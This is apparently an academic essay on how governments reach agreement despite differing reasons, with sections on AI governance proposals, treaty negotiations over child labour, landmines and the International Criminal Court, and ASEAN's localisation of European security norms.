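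China was the new case, because within a decade of Kyoto it had become the largest emitter and far richer, although its share of past emissions remained much smaller. Its duties had therefore grown much more if duties follow wealth than if they follow blame for past emissions. *Kontestation und Normdynamik im Globalen Klimaregime* (2026), a thesis published by Germany's Wuppertal Institute, traces how governments fought over the phrase between Kyoto and the Paris Agreement of 2015, and how those fights changed its meaning. In Paris all countries took on the duty to set targets, and the negotiators kept the phrase, which governments had agreed on more than twenty years earlier, but added a reference to national circumstances.

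### Letting a procedure decide

Defenders of such agreements can reply that C and L don't need a common purpose if they share a procedure. They could appoint a panel to decide what counts as a release and promise to accept its rulings. National legal systems routinely work this way, with people accepting a court's sentence even though they would never agree on the purpose of punishment.

C and L might well sign up to this. Neither knows which cases will arise, and each can expect to win some, as the laboratory system and the flattering program suggest. A government that loses today has a reason to comply if it expects the panel to be useful to it next year. That reason weakens if one side keeps losing, or if a single case matters more than all the others together. L might accept losing over the flattering program, but it is unlikely to do so over the laboratory, because the laboratory is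 why it signed.

The panel would also need some basis for its rulings. If it asks what the rule is for, it has to choose between C's purpose and L's, which reopens the question C and L had agreed to leave alone. It could decide by analogy with earlier cases, as Sunstein's judges often do, but a new treaty has few of those. Governments also dislike giving an outsider the final say on a text, as Müller's criticism of the three-part picture of arguing suggested. Members of the climate convention can discuss new cases at a conference every year, but they have no reliable way to settle them. They never adopted a rule for voting on matters of substance, so they decide by consensus, and a determined minority can hold up decisions.

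### Proposals for AI

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues apply the philosophers' idea to relations between East Asia and the West. Their paper grew out of a 2019 workshop with scholars from British, Chinese and Japanese institutions. They think people tend to underrate how much of the mistrust comes from misunderstanding rather than fundamental disagreement. Where the disagreement is real, they think the two sides can sometimes still agree on practical rules.

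One of their examples is privacy. In late 2019 China's police ministry banned 100 apps for falling short of its rules on personal data, which corrects a common Western prejudice that China cares little about privacy. The example also has the structure of C and L's rule, since one government may restrain companies because individuals have a right against everyone who collects their data, and another because it wants companies under control. The two governments would agree about a careless app but disagree about a police database. The paper acknowledges that deep disagreements remain about the relationship between the individual, society and the state.

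They also cite the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which they say would have been impossible if practical agreement required agreement on fundamentals. But no nuclear-armed state took part in negotiating it. The treaty shows that governments with different philosophies can agree to ban weapons that none of them has, which is a much easier agreement to reach.

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues worry more about two criticisms of this approach. Wong argued in 2009 that norms stripped of their justifications may become too "thin" to have any moral content. In 2006, Søraker raised the related danger that such agreements will be fragile. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues adopt Søraker's own reply, that a norm is more robust when several philosophies support it, as long as each one genuinely does.

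Whether that is right depends on what "robust" means. Suppose each reason for a rule has a one in ten chance of losing its force within a decade, and a government leaves when its reason fails. If C and L rely on the same reason, there is a 90% chance that both stay and a 10% chance that both leave. If they rely on separate reasons that fail independently, the chance that both leave falls to 1%, but the chance that both stay also falls, to 81%, and there is an 18% chance that only one leaves. Separate reasons are therefore safer for a rule that is worth having with one member, such as a domestic ban on a dangerous product, while a shared reason is safer for a rule that needs both, such as a promise not to race each other. This calculation leaves out new cases, which put further strain on separate reasons.

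Some AI policy researchers care most about present harms such as biased algorithms, and others about the dangers of much more capable systems in the future. Stix and Maas propose that the two groups suspend their dispute over priorities wherever it looks intractable and the practical problem is urgent. For instance, both could support norms of caution about publishing AI research that others might misuse. The first group would be concerned about criminals and disinformation, and the second about what may follow from developing advanced systems in the open.

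They acknowledge that agreeing too early on one policy may cut short a conversation that would have led both groups to prefer another. The agreement may also be too vague to act on, such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development". They call this the worst of both worlds, because people stop discussing their differences and still have no policy. They recommend agreeing on concrete measures, such as certification with named safety tests.

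That remedy makes the problem of new cases worse. A list of named tests specifies what everyone should do this year, but next year's systems may have abilities that none of the tests measure. A vague principle doesn't go out of date, but only because it doesn't settle specific cases. Governments could adopt a procedure for revising the list, but they would then need to agree on who revises it. Researchers are also easier to persuade than governments. According to Stix and Maas, both groups of researchers want responsible AI policy and hope to influence the same policymakers, and neither grows stronger when the other falls behind.

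The proposals so far barely cover who gets to write the rule. Gwagwa and Mollema (2024) start with that question in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, which is about a UN agreement on digital technology. They fear that the United States, China and the European Union will write rules for AI that poorer countries can only import. Such rules would impose foreign values and leave people in Africa or Latin America without a recognised way to describe harms that the big powers had not thought of.

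They therefore want two kinds of consensus. In a "recognitive" consensus, governments identify the main benefits and harms of AI, including those that matter only in some regions. In a "procedural" consensus, they agree on how to coordinate and set essential standards, with room for local variation. Recognition has to come first, because a standards body cannot deal with a harm that its members have not acknowledged. This would help C and L, because each would have stated its own fear before signing, and they might have noticed that "release" covered only one of those fears.

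Gwagwa and Mollema also ask for more than Sunstein does. Governments need not share one another's fears, but they have to treat them as legitimate. A government that regards uncensored speech as a right will not easily do this for one that regards it as a harm, and Gwagwa and Mollema do not say how to persuade it. They want the UN to bind governments or at least steer them strongly, and they reject a suggestion that it should only facilitate. But they doubt that the Compact is an adequate place for the discussion, because it is the product of an unjust world order. They would also borrow rule-writing expertise from the European Union while trying to keep the EU from dominating the result.

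## Evidence from the records of treaty negotiations

Governments that back the same treaty for different reasons will usually give different reasons when they explain their votes. Ulbert and colleagues used this as a test in their study of international negotiations. Delegations that end up explaining a treaty in the same terms have probably convinced one another of something, while those that each give their own explanation have probably compromised without changing their views. The records should therefore help show how often governments persuade each other and how often they only agree on a text.

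Ulbert and colleagues chose multilateral negotiations as a hard test of persuasion because diplomats arrive with instructions to defend their country's interests. The researchers first planned to find out whether diplomats argue at all. Diplomats turned out to argue all the time, so the researchers moved on to the harder question of when arguments change what a government believes or wants.

### Signs of persuasion

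The main method was process tracing, which means reconstructing a sequence of events closely enough to see what led to what. Where possible, the researchers lined up everything a delegation had said or written, from its opening position to its final explanation of the result, and looked for the point at which it changed. They also asked how the talks would have gone if nobody had given reasons. They treated five things as signs that arguing had mattered:

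- The result goes against the wishes of the more powerful parties.
- The result goes beyond what the parties wanted at the start, and their original wishes cannot explain it.
- A government, especially a powerful one, changes what it wants and also changes how it justifies its position.
- A delegation openly concedes a point and shifts its position, and no outside event explains the shift.
- By the end, delegations explain their positions or the result in similar terms, which differ from the terms they used at the beginning.

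They did not count the signing of a treaty as a sign of persuasion, which is sensible, since threats and payments produce treaties too.

In June 1990 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in Washington that a united Germany could belong to NATO. President Bush had appealed to the principle that states may choose their own alliances, which the Soviet Union had accepted at Helsinki in 1975, and Gorbachev agreed that it applied to Germany. Risse thinks this argument persuaded him, although the talks were otherwise bargaining. But the Soviet Union was also running out of money that summer and hoped for Western credit, which could explain the concession instead.

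The sign about powerful parties is weaker than it looks, since a powerful government may lose without anyone being persuaded, if the others find that they can go ahead without it. None of the five signs rules out social pressure. At a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a diplomat from a nuclear-weapon state lost his point when he seemed to question the treaty's obligation to disarm. Ulbert and colleagues cite this to show how strongly an agreed norm limits what people can say, but it is no reason to think that the diplomat or his government became any keener on disarmament.

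The most informative sign of persuasion is probably that a government's aims and reasons change together. But a government that gives in to pressure also needs new reasons to offer in public, and it will tend to borrow them from the side that won.

### Which negotiations the project could use

Ulbert and colleagues chose seven negotiations that differed in two ways: how many agreed rules already existed, and whether the parties mainly had to regulate behaviour or divide up costs and benefits. The talks on child labour at the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, and the reviews of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were about regulation and had many agreed rules to draw on. The talks on banning landmines and on creating the International Criminal Court were also about regulation, but started with few agreed rules or procedures. The talks at the UN Conference on Trade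 and Development (UNCTAD), the European Union's internal talks on greenhouse gases and the global climate talks were mainly about dividing costs and benefits. The global climate talks began with few rules and later acquired many, so the project counted them as two cases, for a total of eight.

This was a good design because it did not select negotiations for having ended well, but much of it could not be carried out. The researchers dropped the EU case because they could not get the data. Funding stopped after the first period, and some investigators had to continue on other money while writing their doctoral theses. The project lists no case reports for the Non-Proliferation Treaty or UNCTAD, and its findings do not draw on UNCTAD. Written protocols were available for only four of the eight cases, and researchers could sit in on the talks in two. They interviewed participants in every case,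 but many could not remember who had argued what.

Most of the evidence comes from the negotiations on child labour, landmines, the court and climate. The main claim, that arguments changed what governments wanted, rests on the first three, all of which ended in a treaty. The evidence is therefore skewed towards successful negotiations, even though the original selection of cases was not.

### Child labour

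For years, delegates to the ILO discussed child labour as a problem of development. On this view, children work because their families need the money, and a poor country can do little about it until it grows richer. This had blocked progress because it gave poor governments a respectable reason to wait. Campaigners elsewhere described child labour as a violation of the individual child's human rights. Ulbert and colleagues think this argument alone would not have worked in the ILO, which deals mainly with social rights.

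The ILO's permanent staff moved the talks forward by arguing that child labour prolongs poverty as well as resulting from it. A girl who works instead of going to school will probably earn little as an adult, and may then need her own children's wages. If that is right, a government that cares about development has a reason to act against child labour while the country is still poor. It does not have to rank children's rights above growth, since the same policy serves both.

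This is persuasion about facts in the sense discussed earlier. The Office found a claim about cause and effect that mattered to the people who had been resisting. The poor countries and the campaigners did not need to agree on why child labour is wrong, or on how much that matters compared with other things. The Office was also well placed to make the claim, because its job was to supply such knowledge and it had no exports to protect. If a rich country's trade ministry had made the same claim, poor governments might have suspected that it wanted to keep their goods out.

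The 1999 treaty's narrow scope probably helped too. It covers only the "worst forms" of child labour, such as slavery, prostitution and dangerous work, so governments could join without deciding what they thought about a twelve-year-old who helps on the family farm. A narrower subject makes agreement easier whether or not anyone has learned anything about poverty.

The negotiations also included some plain bargaining. The United States objected to a proposed wording on child soldiers and pressed other delegations to support its view. One of its delegates explained to outside observers that the Senate might otherwise reject the whole convention. Ulbert and colleagues interpret this as a negotiator feeling obliged to justify himself in public. But a delegation that gave way for the reason he offered did so because of the Senate's possible response, without learning anything about child soldiers.

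### Landmines

The argument over landmines was similar. Armies defended mines as useful weapons, and as long as delegates accepted this, a ban seemed to require them to put human rights ahead of security. The International Committee of the Red Cross challenged the armies' claim with a study, which concluded that anti-personnel mines had been of rather modest military use and that the damage they did to the development of many societies far outweighed it. If a government believed the study, it could support a ban without thinking it was giving up much security.

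The setting also changed. The older talks had treated mines as a security matter, which favoured governments and their military experts. When supporters of a ban moved the negotiations elsewhere, campaign groups gained access, which made it easier to present mines as a humanitarian problem. Campaigners also worked on voters at home, who then pressed their governments. Ulbert and colleagues call this "two-level arguing". The persuasion can also run in the other direction, when a negotiator who has changed his mind abroad has to convince his ministers at home. Ulbert and colleagues suspect that two-level arguing needs a democracy with a public that is open to persuasion.

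The project's report on the landmine talks calls them "a case of effective persuasion" in its title. That may be true of many of the governments that signed, but the study and the change of setting happened close together, so their effects are hard to separate. The study did not convince the United States, which continued to say that it needed mines in Korea and never joined the treaty. Moving the talks out of a forum that worked by consensus made it easier for the ban's supporters to finish the treaty without the United States.

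It is also unclear why Britain and France changed policy in mid-1997. Both did so within weeks of an election that had brought in a new government. The Red Cross may have convinced the new ministers, but the policy could have changed without anyone changing their mind, since voters had replaced the people who disagreed.

### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court had hardly any precedent, so its supporters had to frame it by analogy with norms that governments already accepted. They did better than most people had predicted. In 1994 the UN's International Law Commission had drafted plans for a fairly weak court, whose prosecutor could not open a case on his own initiative. Four years later, in Rome, governments approved a court whose prosecutor could do so with the judges' permission. The vote was 120 to 7, with 21 abstentions, and the United States and China were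 among the seven.

Deitelhoff (2009), in *The Discursive Process of Legalization*, attributes the creation of the International Criminal Court to persuasion. She points out that the court severely limits states' sovereignty in return for uncertain benefits, and that major powers opposed the plans. The court would be hard to explain if governments had only pursued the interests they came with, so she concludes that their interests shifted during the talks. Her phrase "islands of persuasion" fits the evidence better than any claim that arguing dominates diplomacy. Risse also uses the phrase, arguing that international negotiations are rarely pure bargaining or pure deliberation but contain islands where persuasion happens.

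Some governments may have wanted the court without any persuasion, because they risked little by voting for it. The court may take up a case only if the national courts are unwilling or unable to deal with it properly, so a country with working courts and few soldiers abroad could expect never to see one of its citizens on trial in The Hague. Such a country gave up some sovereignty in principle but not much in practice. Deitelhoff's explanation is more convincing for governments that had something to fear from the court, or that had at first favoured a weak one.

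*Arguing with law* (2014) offers a rival reading of such debates. It examines American diplomacy over the court and treats legal claims as tools that governments use strategically, without persuading anyone. On this account, legal arguments are especially powerful because an audience can judge them by law's established standards for a good argument. As in rhetorical coercion, a government may lose such an argument and give way without changing its mind.

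Ulbert and colleagues report that the American delegation behaved inconsistently in the court negotiations, so the other delegations lost trust in it and it finally became isolated. Many observers thought this was one of the main reasons the statute passed. This fits both readings, since the other delegations may have stopped believing American arguments or may have stopped caring whether the Americans were satisfied. Finding out which would require knowing what officials in the wavering capitals were writing to each other, which the public statements from Rome don't show.

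### Climate

The climate negotiations started well. Delegates kept referring to the treaties that protect the ozone layer, and they quickly agreed to copy the method of adopting a general framework convention first and leaving the details to later protocols. They also had an official source of knowledge, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises the science for governments. But when the talks turned to who should pay, disagreement over what would be fair repeatedly blocked progress.

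The cases of child labour and landmines suggest that new facts can resolve a conflict between two values, but climate change shows why this sometimes fails. Suppose two equally rich countries agree that cutting their emissions will cost 100 billion dollars, and that one of them caused 80% of past emissions. That country should pay 80 billion if duties follow past emissions, but 50 billion if they follow wealth. The two countries are 30 billion apart even though they accept the same facts. If a better study then shows that the cost is 200 billion, and both believe it, the gap will grow to 60 billion.

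Ulbert and colleagues conclude that parties must agree on principles of fairness before they can divide anything, that they can reach such agreement only by arguing, and that a compromise over principles will collapse once the dividing starts. This last claim is too strong. "Common but differentiated responsibilities" was such a compromise, and governments still agreed on the Kyoto Protocol under it. Parties can evidently divide some things without sharing reasons, at least while their rival principles assign obligations to roughly the same countries.

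### What became of the eight hypotheses

The project began with eight expectations about when arguments work. The table lists them in simplified form, with the conclusions Ulbert and colleagues drew.

| Expectation | Conclusion | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments have more effect where shared rules and procedures are dense | Supported | Skilled promoters of a norm can make up for missing rules |
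| Democracies argue more, and bargain less, with each other than with non-democracies | No firm result | The cases cast doubt on the idea that democracies' negotiators argue better |
| Closed meetings suit arguing when there are few positions and they are fixed | Undecided | Closed meetings helped in some deadlocks but not in the court talks |
| Arguments have more effect when more liberal democracies are speaking and listening | Undecided | A public audience helps if its consent matters and its views are not yet fixed |
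| Arguing succeeds more on regulatory than on distributive problems | Rejected | Bargaining does take over when the parties divide the costs |
| Uncertain governments are easier to persuade | Neither necessary nor sufficient | Uncertainty gives experts an opening, but governments may not listen |
| Neutral, expert or morally respected speakers persuade better | Strongly supported | They lose influence if they seem to take political sides |
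| Arguments that resonate with what listeners already believe persuade better | Strongly supported | Speakers can create resonance by reframing the problem |

The rejection of the fifth hypothesis is the least convincing of these conclusions. Ulbert and colleagues reject it because distributive negotiations also need arguments about fairness, citing the global climate negotiations and the EU case that they had already dropped for lack of data. But the need for such arguments doesn't show that they succeed. The three negotiations in which arguments appear to have changed governments' minds were all about regulation, and the one distributive negotiation with much evidence stalled. Four cases prove little, but this is the pattern that the rejected hypothesis predicts.

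Support for the first expectation is mixed for a similar reason. The negotiations on landmines and the court started with few agreed rules, yet they are among the project's best cases of persuasion. The proposed explanation is that someone has to "activate" a norm by connecting it with the problem at hand, and a skilful promoter can do this with general humanitarian law if nothing more specific exists. This is plausible, and it fits the idea that governments can argue without sharing much of a worldview. But it also makes the expectation hard to refute, because any success without dense rules can be credited to a good promoter.

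Resonance has the same problem, because once a delegation has accepted an argument, one can always find some earlier belief that the argument fits. A stricter test would be to predict, before the talks, which of several arguments will resonate with which delegations, and then check. The finding about credible speakers is less vulnerable to this problem, because reputations exist before the negotiation starts. The Red Cross had done humanitarian work for more than a century when it wrote about mines. Similarly, small countries often provide the chairs of negotiations because other delegations expect them to have fewer interests to protect.

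In the child labour, landmine and court talks, reframing moved governments that already knew what they wanted, which contradicts the common assumption that uncertainty makes governments easier to persuade. Unsure governments often asked for expert advice instead of acting, since commissioning a study can put off a decision.

Ulbert and colleagues themselves say that they could hardly establish firm conclusions about *when* arguing works. They are confident only that it sometimes does.

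### Checkel's interviews

Researchers can ask the people involved about what the records leave out. Checkel interviewed 85 participants in debates about citizenship and the rights of minorities, some of them twice. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, was encouraging its members to accept dual citizenship and to give minorities more cultural rights. Checkel studied how officials in Germany and Ukraine responded to these norms at home, so his evidence is about what happens after negotiations end.

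He expects persuasion to work best on people who face a new or uncertain situation and have few settled beliefs that contradict the message. It should also help if the persuader reasons instead of lecturing and is a respected member of a group the listener belongs to or wants to join, and if the two can talk in private, away from political pressure.

Germany met few of these conditions. Its citizenship law dated from 1913 and rested on descent, and most senior politicians had grown up with that idea. Activists collected over a million signatures for dual citizenship, and churches joined the campaign. Most of these campaigners had wanted reform long before they heard of the Council's norms, which they used to pressure the government. When Checkel showed a draft of the Council's new treaty to the leader of a Turkish immigrant organisation in Berlin, he was thrilled to have "additional ammunition".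 Chancellor Kohl did not change his position. The law changed in 1999, after he had lost an election to a younger generation of politicians. Checkel found only hints of persuasion, mostly among young Christian Democrats who said that talking to immigrant groups had made them reconsider.

Moscow had made the important decisions in Soviet times, so newly independent Ukraine had few officials with experience of nationality policy. Petro Chaliy, who ran the citizenship department in the president's administration, had been an academic working on constitutional law and local self-government. From 1993 a commission under Boris Tarasyuk, the first deputy foreign minister, met repeatedly in private and took advice from experts from the Council of Europe. Ukraine adopted a civic definition of citizenship, which does not depend on ethnic descent, and wrote it into its 1996 constitution.

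Checkel asked participants whether their exchanges most resembled coercion, bargaining, imitation or persuasion, and most chose persuasion. He reasons that someone pretending to be persuaded would have given different accounts in different settings, and he found that Chaliy's articles and reports matched the interviews. This is better evidence than a public speech, but an official can repeat an untrue account consistently, and saying he was persuaded flatters both him and his advisers.

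The official purpose of Tarasyuk's commission was to get Ukraine into the Council of Europe, which gave the commission's members a strong reason to favor the Council's norms. Ukraine had also passed an inclusive citizenship law in 1991 and a law on minorities in 1992, before the commission existed, so the commission can at most explain what came later. However, Ukraine joined the Council in November 1995 and adopted its constitution in June 1996, when it already had the membership it wanted, although the Council was still monitoring whether it kept its promises.

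Checkel calls his two cases a plausibility probe and rightly acknowledges that they cannot separate the effects of his five conditions, since all five appeared together in Ukraine. His findings are also hard to reconcile with those from the court negotiations, where Ulbert and colleagues found that public meetings did more to persuade than private ones.

If Checkel is right about Ukraine, officials there were easy to persuade because they had no developed view of citizenship and because the few people who had to be persuaded were well insulated from everyone else. Persuading them was quite different from persuading people who hold an opposing worldview. Kohl is the closest case of that in his study.

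### China in security institutions

China is a better test of that harder problem. *Social States* (2008), by the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston, examines China's participation in international security institutions between 1980 and 2000. Chinese leaders of that period largely saw world politics as a contest for power, and they had good reason to suspect that other countries had designed these institutions for their own benefit.

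Johnston distinguishes three processes that look alike from outside: mimicry, social influence (his term for social pressure) and persuasion. A newcomer may mimic others because it does not yet know how to behave. Chinese diplomats did some of this when they entered the disarmament talks in Geneva and picked up the working habits of other delegations.

Johnston's main example of social influence is the treaty banning nuclear tests, which China signed in 1996. China had carried out fewer than fifty tests and the United States more than a thousand, so a ban threatened to make China's disadvantage permanent. Johnston argues that China's leaders signed because they wanted to look like a responsible great power, and blocking a treaty that most of the world supported would have hurt that image. In his view, threats and payments do not explain the decision. The leaders could care about their image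 without believing that the ban was good for China.

Johnston's best evidence for persuasion comes from the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security dialogue founded in 1994 that adapted a foreign idea to Southeast Asian habits. China joined warily, fearing that the United States would use the forum against it. By the end of the 1990s, the Chinese officials who dealt with the forum were defending multilateral security talks inside their own government. The forum had little power to punish or reward them, so Johnston thinks taking part changed their views.

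Their jobs may partly explain this, since diplomats who run their country's policy towards a forum gain from its importance. Taking part in the forum also required little sacrifice. Governments were expected to talk, consult and publish some information about their armed forces, whereas under the test ban China had to give up a means of improving its weapons. Johnston himself attributes China's decision to sign the ban to concern for its image.

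## How Southeast Asian states adapted foreign norms

The forum that seems to have changed Chinese officials' minds began as a European idea, which Southeast Asian governments at first opposed. Between 1986 and 1990, Soviet, Canadian and Australian leaders proposed a security organisation for Asia and the Pacific along European lines. The six members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) feared it would threaten their own way of doing things. By 1994 they had removed most of what they disliked about the proposals and were running such an organisation themselves. Acharya built his theory of localisation on this episode and on another from 1998, when ASEAN rejected a foreign idea almost completely.

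### Teaching, matching and borrowing

Acharya criticizes early research on norms for treating diffusion as teaching. In this account, foreign campaigners bring a universal norm, such as the ban on landmines, and local people either learn it or resist it. Researchers tend to treat this resistance as illegitimate, although the people resisting may be defending a norm of their own. Acharya accepts that diffusion sometimes works this way, but thinks it does so in only a small share of cases.

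Other scholars paid more attention to the receiving country. Checkel used the term "cultural match" for a foreign norm that already agrees with a country's public debate, its laws and the habits of its officials, and he expected such norms to spread faster. Acharya found this idea too static because it can explain why a norm that clashes with local beliefs spreads poorly, but not how people sometimes remove the clash.

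Campaigners often try to overcome a mismatch between a new norm and an audience's existing beliefs by framing the issue in a helpful light, or by grafting, attaching the new norm to one the audience already accepts. Opponents of chemical weapons, for example, appealed to the much older norm against poison. According to Acharya, outsiders usually do the framing and grafting, and they change how a norm is presented more than what it requires. In localisation, local actors take the lead and change the content as well. They may graft the foreign norm onto one of their own, prune the parts that don't fit, and adjust some of their own practices to accommodate the rest.

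He took this idea from historians of early Southeast Asia. Earlier scholars thought conquerors or merchants had brought Indian religion and politics to the region. The Dutch historian Jacob van Leur argued instead that local rulers had sought these ideas out, because the Hindu notion of a universal sovereign raised a king's authority. (Later historians think he overstated the point.) The rulers still believed that a leader's power came from his own spiritual energy. Thais likewise accepted Buddhism without giving up their local spirits, and put both in the same shrines.

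Acharya argues that people borrow in this way when they think their own institutions are inadequate but not harmful. If they have already turned against a local practice, a foreign norm can replace it outright. The campaign against foot-binding in China succeeded around 1900 because Chinese reformers already wanted to improve the position of women. A campaign against female circumcision in Kenya failed in the 1930s because nationalists saw the practice as part of their identity.

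Acharya divides localisation into four stages and gives a condition for each.

| Stage | What happens | Condition for going further |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance | Local actors doubt that the norm is useful and fear for their own institutions | Parts of the existing order remain strong, while others look inadequate or discredited |
| Local initiative | Some local actors take up the norm and present it as valuable to their own audience | These actors are willing and credible, and nobody takes them for stooges of outsiders |
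| Adaptation | They graft and prune the norm, and may adjust local practices too | The norm can attach to an existing one and adds to the local order without replacing it |
| Amplification | New institutions grow out of the mixture, with local influence still visible | The borrowing wins wider recognition for some local norms |

Localisation depends heavily on "insider proponents", credible local actors who argue for a foreign norm in local terms. Anthropologists have studied similar people as translators of human rights. In the Soviet Union, for instance, some defence experts wanted forces that could defend the country but not threaten others. They revived a defensive tradition from Soviet history so that critics at home could not accuse them of copying the West. Acharya also expects more localisation in societies that think of themselves as unique, since they rarely adopt foreign norms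 wholesale.

He expects these changes to last because local actors chose them. Once people are used to the foreign norm, the changes may even help it replace the local one entirely.

### From common security to cooperative security

An international commission under the Swedish politician Olof Palme set out the European idea of "common security" in 1982. It argued mainly that rivals cannot become safe by arming against each other and have to seek security together. In Asia, people associated the idea with the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe (CSCE), which included both sides of the Cold War. CSCE members let observers from the other side watch their large military exercises and treated human rights as a matter of regional security.

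Mikhail Gorbachev suggested a Pacific conference modelled on the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe (CSCE) in 1986. Canada's foreign minister, Joe Clark, later proposed a Pacific adaptation of the CSCE, and his Australian counterpart, Gareth Evans, wanted a "Europe-style" conference for Asia.

These proposals threatened three of ASEAN's practices. Its members had avoided military cooperation as a group, partly because China and Vietnam had denounced ASEAN as a front for an American-backed alliance. They had also declared Southeast Asia a Zone of Peace, Freedom and Neutrality, in which outside powers should have as small a role as possible. The new organisation would give those powers a seat. And they preferred informal consultation to legal obligations, a style they called the "ASEAN Way". Indonesia's foreign minister, Ali Alatas, later told Acharya, "You cannot just take European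 institutions and plant them in Asia".

Evans responded by dropping the comparison with the CSCE and praising ASEAN's record as a basis for wider cooperation. Most of the reworking took place in ASEAN-ISIS, a network of think tanks from five member countries. It held "second track" meetings, where Asian and Western scholars and policymakers could discuss security outside formal diplomacy. There, participants reworked "common security" into "cooperative security". The network's 1991 paper, *A Time for Initiative*, called for dialogues leading to a regional security institution, so governments could now treat the idea as a local one.

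The think tanks had a practical reason to want a new forum. ASEAN had spent years dealing with the war in Cambodia and owed much of its reputation to that work, but the war was ending. A forum would give ASEAN new work and a larger international role. In January 1992 ASEAN's leaders agreed to discuss security with outsiders through their existing meetings. Japan's foreign minister, Taro Nakayama, also drew on the think tanks' ideas in proposing to build on those meetings. The ASEAN Regional Forum first met in Bangkok in 1994, and its members included China, Russia, Japan and the United States.

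| Part of the European model | What ASEAN did with it |
|---|---|
| Security with rivals instead of deterrence | Kept it, since ASEAN had always refused to become a military alliance |
| Membership for all the major powers | Kept it, and gave up the aim of excluding outsiders from regional security |
| Formal, binding measures to build confidence | Made them voluntary |
| Intrusive verification, with inspections | Dropped it |
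| The link between domestic politics and regional security | Dropped it |
| Resolution of conflicts | Softened it to "elaboration of approaches to conflicts" |

ASEAN also kept control of the forum, so the major powers joined on terms written by a group of much weaker states. The forum had no secretariat of its own, held its annual ministerial meetings only in ASEAN countries, and endorsed ASEAN's Treaty of Amity and Cooperation, which stresses non-interference, as a code of conduct.

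Acharya's account of why ASEAN changed its position relies partly on interviews with the people involved, many conducted in 2001 or later. The officials had an incentive to remember shaping the ideas themselves rather than adopting them from others. But the design of the ASEAN Regional Forum supports their account, because it resembles ASEAN far more than it resembles the CSCE.

### The failure of flexible engagement

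In 1997 a financial crisis spread from Thailand across the region, and critics blamed ASEAN for having no system of financial surveillance. Surin Pitsuwan, Thailand's new foreign minister, proposed that members should be able to speak openly about one another's domestic affairs when these affected their neighbours. He presented this as a way to deal with financial crises, drugs and migration. According to Acharya, Surin's real aim was greater political openness, and he drew on Western ideas about humanitarian intervention and democracy promotion.

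Pitsuwan had also pruned his proposal. Malaysia's deputy prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, had suggested "constructive intervention", meaning help with elections, legal reform and civil society. Pitsuwan at first used the same phrase, but Thai officials found it too radical and replaced it with "flexible engagement". Pitsuwan did not mention sanctions or coercion. He also tried grafting, through a Thai government paper that affirmed non-interference and argued that frank comment on a shared problem did not violate it.

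His colleagues rejected this. Singapore's foreign minister, S. Jayakumar, credited non-interference with keeping the members from fighting each other since 1967, and said that abandoning it would be the quickest way to ruin ASEAN. Others feared that China would object and that the new forum would suffer. Pitsuwan dropped the term at the foreign ministers' meeting in Manila in July 1998. ASEAN settled for "enhanced interaction", which produced an informal system for monitoring members' economies and a group of three ministers to handle political crises. The ministers were instructed to stay out of internal affairs, and the group was never put into practice.

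Acharya uses his conditions to explain why ASEAN accepted cooperative security but not flexible engagement. Members had already lost faith in the neutrality zone that cooperative security displaced, but they still believed in non-interference, which flexible engagement challenged. A regional network supported cooperative security, while flexible engagement had the backing of a couple of individual politicians. ASEAN could also build cooperative security on its older norms and was likely to gain prestige from it, whereas flexible engagement threatened to reduce ASEAN's prestige.

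The norm of non-interference could explain both outcomes more simply. When ASEAN adapted common security in 1994, it removed the link between domestic politics and regional security. In 1998 it rejected flexible engagement, which would have restored a mild form of that link. The number and standing of the insider proponents may therefore have mattered much less.

### Power, crisis and regime security

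American power does not explain why ASEAN accepted a regional forum and rejected flexible engagement. The administration of George H. W. Bush at first opposed the forum because it might weaken America's alliances with individual Asian countries. Flexible engagement was closer to what Western governments wanted, especially over Burma's military regime. The European Union had threatened to block economic cooperation if ASEAN admitted Burma, but ASEAN admitted it in 1997. Flexible engagement was also proposed during a severe crisis, when one would expect governments to be most open to new ideas.

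Acharya calls the result a damning indication of the limits of explanations based on power. That goes too far. The great powers may not have chosen the norm, but ASEAN could hardly have created the forum without them, and they had little to object to in the pruned version. Washington had feared for its alliances, but the forum left them alone, and American officials came to accept it as a supplement to them. China had worried that its neighbours would gang up on it over disputed territory. Chinese officials told Acharya that they accepted the forum largely because it would not organise defence cooperation or give the United States a privileged role.

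The political scientist Michael Leifer thought that ASEAN mainly wanted to keep the United States involved in the region after the Cold War. Acharya replies that only Singapore and Thailand had this aim, and that offering bases would have served it better. This is evidence against Leifer's theory as a full explanation, but the aim may still explain why those two of the six members agreed.

The Asian financial crisis also had more effect than Acharya allows. ASEAN started monitoring its members' economies in 1998, in direct response to what had gone wrong. It refused to discuss their domestic politics more generally, but it was less obvious how such discussions would have prevented a currency collapse.

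Regime security is the most serious rival explanation. Authoritarian governments had an obvious interest in silencing their neighbours, whatever they believed about appropriate behaviour. Acharya answers that ASEAN's norms already incorporated this interest. If so, these cases cannot show whether the norm or the interest explains how governments behaved. He also points out that Thailand and the Philippines, which were more democratic, stayed loyal to the consensus after losing the argument. But they could not have changed ASEAN by themselves, so defying the consensus would have gained them little.

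More recent theory puts more weight on material pressure. *Neither convergence nor resistance* compares how Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines deal with the political and technological norms that come with China's Digital Silk Road, its programme of digital projects abroad. It treats the outcomes as mixtures of foreign and local influence, in which either may dominate. The conditions it lists for these outcomes include economic dependence, the capacity of local institutions and a government's wish to avoid relying on a single great power.

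### Diffusion or dilution

Acharya says that pruning should leave a norm's "core attributes" intact, but people can disagree about what the core is. If the core of common security is that rivals should discuss their security together, the norm spread to a region that had never had a permanent organisation for such talks, but it did not spread if the core is that rivals should let each other carry out checks.

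Verification matters because it gives governments evidence that an interested party does not control. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its neighbour is secretly building up its forces. The neighbour then publishes a reassuring report. It would certainly do this if it had nothing to hide, but it would also do it nine times out of ten if it were building up its forces. By the rule for revising odds used earlier, the government should lower its estimate only to 28%. If it instead had an inspection that found nothing, and that would miss a real build-up one time in five, it should lower its estimate from 30% to 8%. ASEAN kept measures like the report and dropped those like the inspection.

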